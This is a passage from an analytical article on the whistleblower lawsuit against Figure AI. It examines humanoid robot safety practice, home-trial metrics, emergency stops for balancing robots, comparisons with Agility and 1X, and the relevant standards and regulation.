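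The post was about the robot's battery, which Gruendel said Figure believed was the safest lithium-ion battery in any humanoid on the market. A company can be careful about battery fires and still not be careful enough about moving arms, and employees tend to be polite about their employers on LinkedIn. The wording is broad enough that it could embarrass Gruendel in front of a jury, but it doesn't contradict his account of July and August. Earlier drafts might show whether he or a marketing department chose the wording.

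Figure's most plausible defence may be that the two sides disagreed about priorities. Executives may have wanted a safety engineer who would accept some risk in a prototype and fix it in the next model, while Gruendel wanted requirements and certifications first. According to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, he alleges that they thought giving the safety team the power to stop a release was incompatible with the company's speed. People at a start-up can disagree about that in good faith, and an executive may reasonably lose patience with a colleague who won't compromise.

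This defence is legally risky for Figure because the company needs a reason for the dismissal that is independent of the warnings, such as missed deadlines, poor test reports or mistreatment of staff. If "poor performance" means that Gruendel was too insistent about the risk of people getting hurt, Figure would come close to admitting his case. His managers' notes on his work in August should show which it was.

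## What the case suggests about safety practice at humanoid start-ups

Outsiders can compare what Figure has announced about safety with what it has published since and with what other makers do, though they can't read the company's internal messages.

### Figure's public safety record

In late January 2025 Figure announced that it was building a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety at its headquarters. Digital Watch's *Figure AI tackles workplace safety for robots* reported that Gruendel was to lead the center, which would test how well the robots kept their balance, detected people and navigated. That month Figure also announced a plan to ship 100,000 robots within four years, according to Robotics 24/7's *Figure AI intends to ship 100,000 humanoids by 2029*.

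Gruendel wrote in the announcement that Figure had settled "a formal plan" with an independent laboratory, according to Kowatek's *Figure AI details plan to improve humanoid robot safety in the workplace*. The laboratory would certify the robot's battery, electrical system and functional safety control system, which has to make the robot safe when something else fails. Figure had therefore publicly committed to outside certification about seven months before it allegedly abandoned certification of the E-stop. The laboratory's records should show how far the work got.

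It is unclear what became of the centre after Gruendel left. Coverage of Figure in 2026 has been mostly about home trials, factory output and computing deals, with no mention of results from the centre or a new head. Figure may have moved the work to another team.

According to the *Figure AI* page of Kris Yotam's wiki, the company advertises Figure 03 as having soft materials, foam of several densities and a battery that has passed the UN38.3 tests. Those tests cover hazards in transporting lithium batteries, such as vibration and short circuits, and do not measure how hard a robot's arm can hit.

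Foam padding on the robot reduces the peak force of a blow to the head. In the spring model behind the ISO/TS 15066 limits, the padding acts as a second spring between the robot and the head. If the foam were as stiff as the head (an assumption for illustration), the combined stiffness would halve and the peak force would fall by about 30%. A blow of 2,600 N would become one of about 1,800 N, provided the foam could compress by 12 mm. A thinner layer would flatten completely and protect less. Outsiders can't know how much the padding helps unless Figure publishes impact measurements.

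Figure also tests how its robots cope with failures. Sourcery's *First-Ever Full Tour of Figure's Humanoid HQ* describes a laboratory where staff push robots and introduce software faults, and a project to keep a robot going after it loses a knee mid-task. Such work could prevent falls, but a tour can't establish how often the robots pass these tests.

The BMW pilot provides less evidence about safety than its length suggests. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reported that BMW counted about 1,250 operating hours and put up additional barriers and partitions. Fortune (2025) reported that a Figure robot at the plant worked only during off-hours until some time in March 2025. These precautions were sensible, but they made the pilot a poor test of whether robots could work safely beside people.

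Even 1,250 hours beside people without an injury would not have been enough to show that the robot was safe. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something hasn't happened in *n* hours, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n* per hour (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For 1,250 hours, that is one injury every 417 hours, or nearly five a year for someone who spends 2,000 hours a year beside the robot.

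### The Helix 2.5 home trials

Figure's most detailed published test concerns housework. In September 2026 the company reported that robots running Helix 2.5 had completed 237 of 420 household tasks, or 56%, in 30 homes where it had not trained them. Adcock (2026) wrote that Figure had rented the homes, which were in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. According to Salvador, a version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%.

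The gap between 9% and 56% is good evidence that the dataset helped, because Figure kept the other training conditions the same. Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that no independent party has tested Figure's home demonstrations.

Neither percentage measures safety. A robot that knocks over a toddler and then makes the bed would count as a success, and one that gives up on a towel without harming anyone would count as a failure. A company could even raise its score by making the robot less cautious, because a robot that stops whenever somebody comes near will finish fewer tasks. A safety test would record falls, near misses, and unwanted contacts and their force, and it would have to include people who behave unpredictably. It is unclear whether anyone besides Figure's staff was in the rented homes.

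The number of trials is also small for this purpose. According to *Figure CEO Says Humanoid Robots Could Soon Enter Homes* (2026), Adcock wants a robot to do the laundry and dishes every day and tidy the house several times a day. At four tasks a day, one household would get through 420 tasks in 15 weeks. If nobody was hurt in the trials, the rule of thumb still allows one injury in every 140 tasks, or one every five weeks in that household. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials can't show that it is.

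Adcock has given different impressions of how soon Figure will sell to households. In May 2026 he said people would be able to lease a Figure 03 "in the near term" for something like $600 a month. In an interview published on 16 November, he said he hoped a robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, but would not promise it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports him as saying that Figure would sell to consumers only once it had proven the robot safe and reliable.

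This is close to what Gruendel says he was asking for, but it doesn't specify what would count as proof or who would judge it. A roadmap attributed to Adcock in Metatrends' *Figure's General Purpose Robot* lists safety validation for 2027–2028, alongside pilots that grow from tens of homes to thousands. Figure will eventually have to put some robots near families to learn how the robots behave around them. But if Figure validates safety during those pilots, the first households will be exposed to the risk it is trying to measure.

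### Agility Robotics and 1X

Figure's rival Agility Robotics, based in Oregon, sells a humanoid called Digit to warehouses and factories, while another rival, the Californian company 1X, is selling its NEO robot directly to households.

Agility required customers to keep earlier Digits behind physical barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work without them. The robot uses sensors and AI to detect people nearby, and stops or sits down when necessary to avoid a collision. It is due to ship in 2027. 1X can't use barriers, because NEO has to share rooms with its owners. Salvador reports that NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month, with US deliveries starting in 2026.

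1X addresses impact force more directly than Agility does. NEO weighs about 30 kg, less than half as much as an F.02, and its motors pull on tendons under a soft covering. A lighter limb hits less hard at the same speed. Agility has concentrated on keeping people out of the robot's reach, which protects them well only while they stay out of reach. Comparable impact measurements for Digit, NEO and Figure 03 would be more useful than these descriptions.

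Agility has published the most about how its robots can be stopped. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists an E-stop button, a controlled stop and a separate safety controller. According to Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026), the company is adding a hand-held device for Digit 5 that lets a supervisor stop a robot. NEO's owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks. This may prevent some mistakes, but a person watching over an internet connection could hardly stop a sudden blow.

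Agility is also ahead on outside certification. It announced in *Beyond the Hype* that Digit had passed a field inspection at a customer's site by a laboratory recognised by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Such an inspection covers only the equipment inspected in that installation, so the result doesn't apply to Digit 5 walking around without a barrier. Controls, Drives & Automation reported that Agility would have Digit's safety software checked in a laboratory run by the chipmaker Nvidia before final certification by a third party.

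None of the three companies appears to publish a regular count of injuries, falls and near misses. Agility's customers have run Digit for more than 65,000 hours, but mostly with a barrier between the robot and people, so those hours provide little evidence about close contact. In its essay *The Realistic Pathway to Home*, Agility acknowledges that its robots fall and have accidents, which it considers acceptable inside a closed work cell. The essay also argues that a robot that works 95% of the time isn't good enough for a home, and that safety means a calculated risk of injury that third parties have validated. That is a better way to define safety than by a task score. The argument also suits Agility commercially, since the company sells to industry and some of its competitors are targeting homes.

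The comparison with Agility shows that a humanoid company could set up barriers, a stop function and an outside inspection while still selling robots. If Gruendel's account is accurate, it would be hard to blame the technology for Figure's failure to do the same for its own staff. The comparison doesn't show that Agility's robots are safer than Figure's.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

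A fixed robot arm is fairly easy to stop because brakes lock its joints when someone cuts the power. A walking robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so without power it falls. In Stacker's *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses*, Agility co-founder Jonathan Hurst gives this as the reason the company's humanoid robot, Digit, works behind a barrier.

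A fall can be worse than the movement that someone wanted to stop. The F.02 weighed about 70 kg and stood about 1.7 metres tall. Treat it as a stiff, uniform rod that tips over from its feet. All its potential energy turns into rotation, and the top reaches the floor at

v = √(3gL)

where g is gravitational acceleration and L is the rod's length. That gives about 7 metres per second, faster than the 5 metres per second estimated earlier for the arm in Gruendel's tests. A real robot's knees would probably buckle and change the result, but a child or a kneeling technician could still be badly hurt. People are also most likely to press an E-stop when somebody is close to the robot.

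The general standard for emergency stops allows either a Category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, or a Category 1 stop, which keeps the power on while the machine comes to rest and then cuts it. Digit has a Category 1 stop, which for a biped can mean sitting or kneeling before the power goes off.

A Category 1 stop takes time and depends on the robot still being able to control itself. If someone presses the button because the balance software has failed, the same software may be unable to lower the robot safely. Agility's safety controller meets "performance level d", which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours for the safety function concerned. That is a demanding level, but the controller's rating doesn't cover all the software the robot needs to sit down without toppling.

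Designers can reduce the danger from falls by making robots lighter or lower, giving them wheels, or keeping people beyond falling distance, but the robots still need an emergency stop. Melonee Wise, then a senior executive at Agility, said that many humanoids lacked one, "and that is against the safety standard", in a remark quoted by Kowatek. Wise was talking about competitors, but anyone with access to their robots could check the claim.

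### Standards and law

ISO is writing a standard for this problem, ISO 25785-1, which will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, whether they use legs or wheels. The ISO catalogue listed it as a committee draft in mid-2026, so experts were still reviewing the text. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026). The standard will therefore probably not be finished before about mid-2028. Digit 5 and Figure's larger home pilots are due before then.

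Agility helped write the draft. Makers know the engineering best, but they have an interest in rules their own robots can meet.

ISO 25785-1 will not cover homes. The closest existing standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482, published in 2014 for personal care robots, including mobile servants. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more broadly. The 2014 edition predates any serious attempt to sell walking humanoids to families, so a maker that follows it still has to work out much of the risk assessment for itself. ISO has also started a standard for requirements common to industrial and service robots, but it was still a working draft in January 2026, according to *ISO/WD 25874*, a catalogue entry from DPS, the Albanian standards body.

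These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. US federal workplace law has no specific rule for humanoids. OSHA relies on its general machine-guarding rule and the General Duty Clause, as AIPlusInfo explains. The clause requires employers to remove recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. California enforces its own workplace rules, so a state inspector would normally handle any inspection of Figure.

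Federal rules require employers to record most work injuries that need more than first aid, but not near misses. If a robot punched a refrigerator, as Gruendel alleges, Figure would not have had to log it as an injury. The company could therefore have a clean official record even if his account is true.

US consumer product law mostly applies after a sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve household robots in advance, but companies must tell it promptly when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and it can seek a recall. People injured by a robot can also sue its maker. These rules give makers reasons to be careful, but they don't require a maker to show its impact measurements to an independent expert before the first delivery.

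The European Union will be stricter in one respect. From 20 January 2027, its Machinery Regulation will class some machines that use AI for safety functions as high-risk and require an outside body to assess them before sale. The high-risk category covers machine-learning safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour", and companies may disagree about whether that includes a neural network that stops learning once it leaves the factory. They may also try to avoid the category by using AI to choose the robot's movements and conventional software to enforce limits on speed and force. That could be a good outcome, because engineers can test conventional limits more thoroughly than a neural network.

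### From one company to an industry

Some critics see the lawsuit as a sign of a wider problem. Dozens of companies are competing to build a useful humanoid, and Adcock puts the potential market at about $40 trillion, according to TIME. Companies can show investors a video of a robot folding towels, but not an injury that safety work prevented. At least until the next funding round, an executive with limited money and engineers therefore gains more from adding a new skill than from slowing the robot's arm or certifying its stop function.

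Demonstrations make this worse because they show the robot under favourable conditions. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit estimates that humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in the systems they need to learn from rare failures. iMerit sells data services to AI developers, so it has an interest in that estimate, but the underlying point is sound because a company can film a good run on its first day, while evidence about rare accidents takes thousands of hours to collect.

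Gruendel says that two prospective investors liked his safety roadmap. If so, some investors in humanoid robots cared about safety, and the weakness was that nobody outside Figure checked whether the company followed the roadmap after they had invested.

Defenders of the industry can reasonably answer the charge that the F.02 was dangerous by saying that prototypes normally are. Engineers find faults by running machines that still have them, and if a robot punches a refrigerator in a laboratory, that may be a reason to fix it before anyone buys one. This reply is weak against the charge that employees stood next to the robot without protection, because the usual way to test a hazardous prototype is to keep people away from it.

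Makers also have commercial reasons to prevent injuries. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that "you cannot put 150 robots into a warehouse" if each needs its own walls, so a robot that is safe near people is worth more to Agility. An accident can also badly damage a company's business. In October 2023, a car operated by the self-driving company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year.

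The market incentive to prevent injuries is strong for a company with products among the public, but weaker for one whose robots mostly endanger its own staff. In California, employees hurt at work normally receive workers' compensation and can't sue their employer for more. A prototype accident is also easier to keep out of the news. Market pressure may therefore protect the staff at a start-up's headquarters less than it will protect customers.

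The strongest objection to generalizing from this case is that lawsuits are not a representative sample. Safety engineers whose employers listen to them don't sue, and a dismissed employee may sue whether or not the company was careless. With dozens of humanoid companies, one such case would be unsurprising even if most of them were careful. But confidentiality agreements, private arbitration and fear of harming one's career can also keep justified complaints out of court, so the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to how common poor safety practice is.

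If a jury believed everything Gruendel says, the case would show that a company with over a billion dollars in new funding could neglect its employees' safety without an outside body stopping it. That would be a good reason to inspect other humanoid makers, but it would not show that they behave the same way. Figure, Agility and 1X already differ too much for one company to represent the rest.

Evidence about the industry would be better if every maker reported the same figures in the same way: hours robots work within reach of people, unwanted contacts and their force, falls, and failed stops. Airlines and self-driving car companies already report some incidents to regulators. Humanoid makers could start by reporting on their own test floors, where their robots have probably had most of their contact with people.
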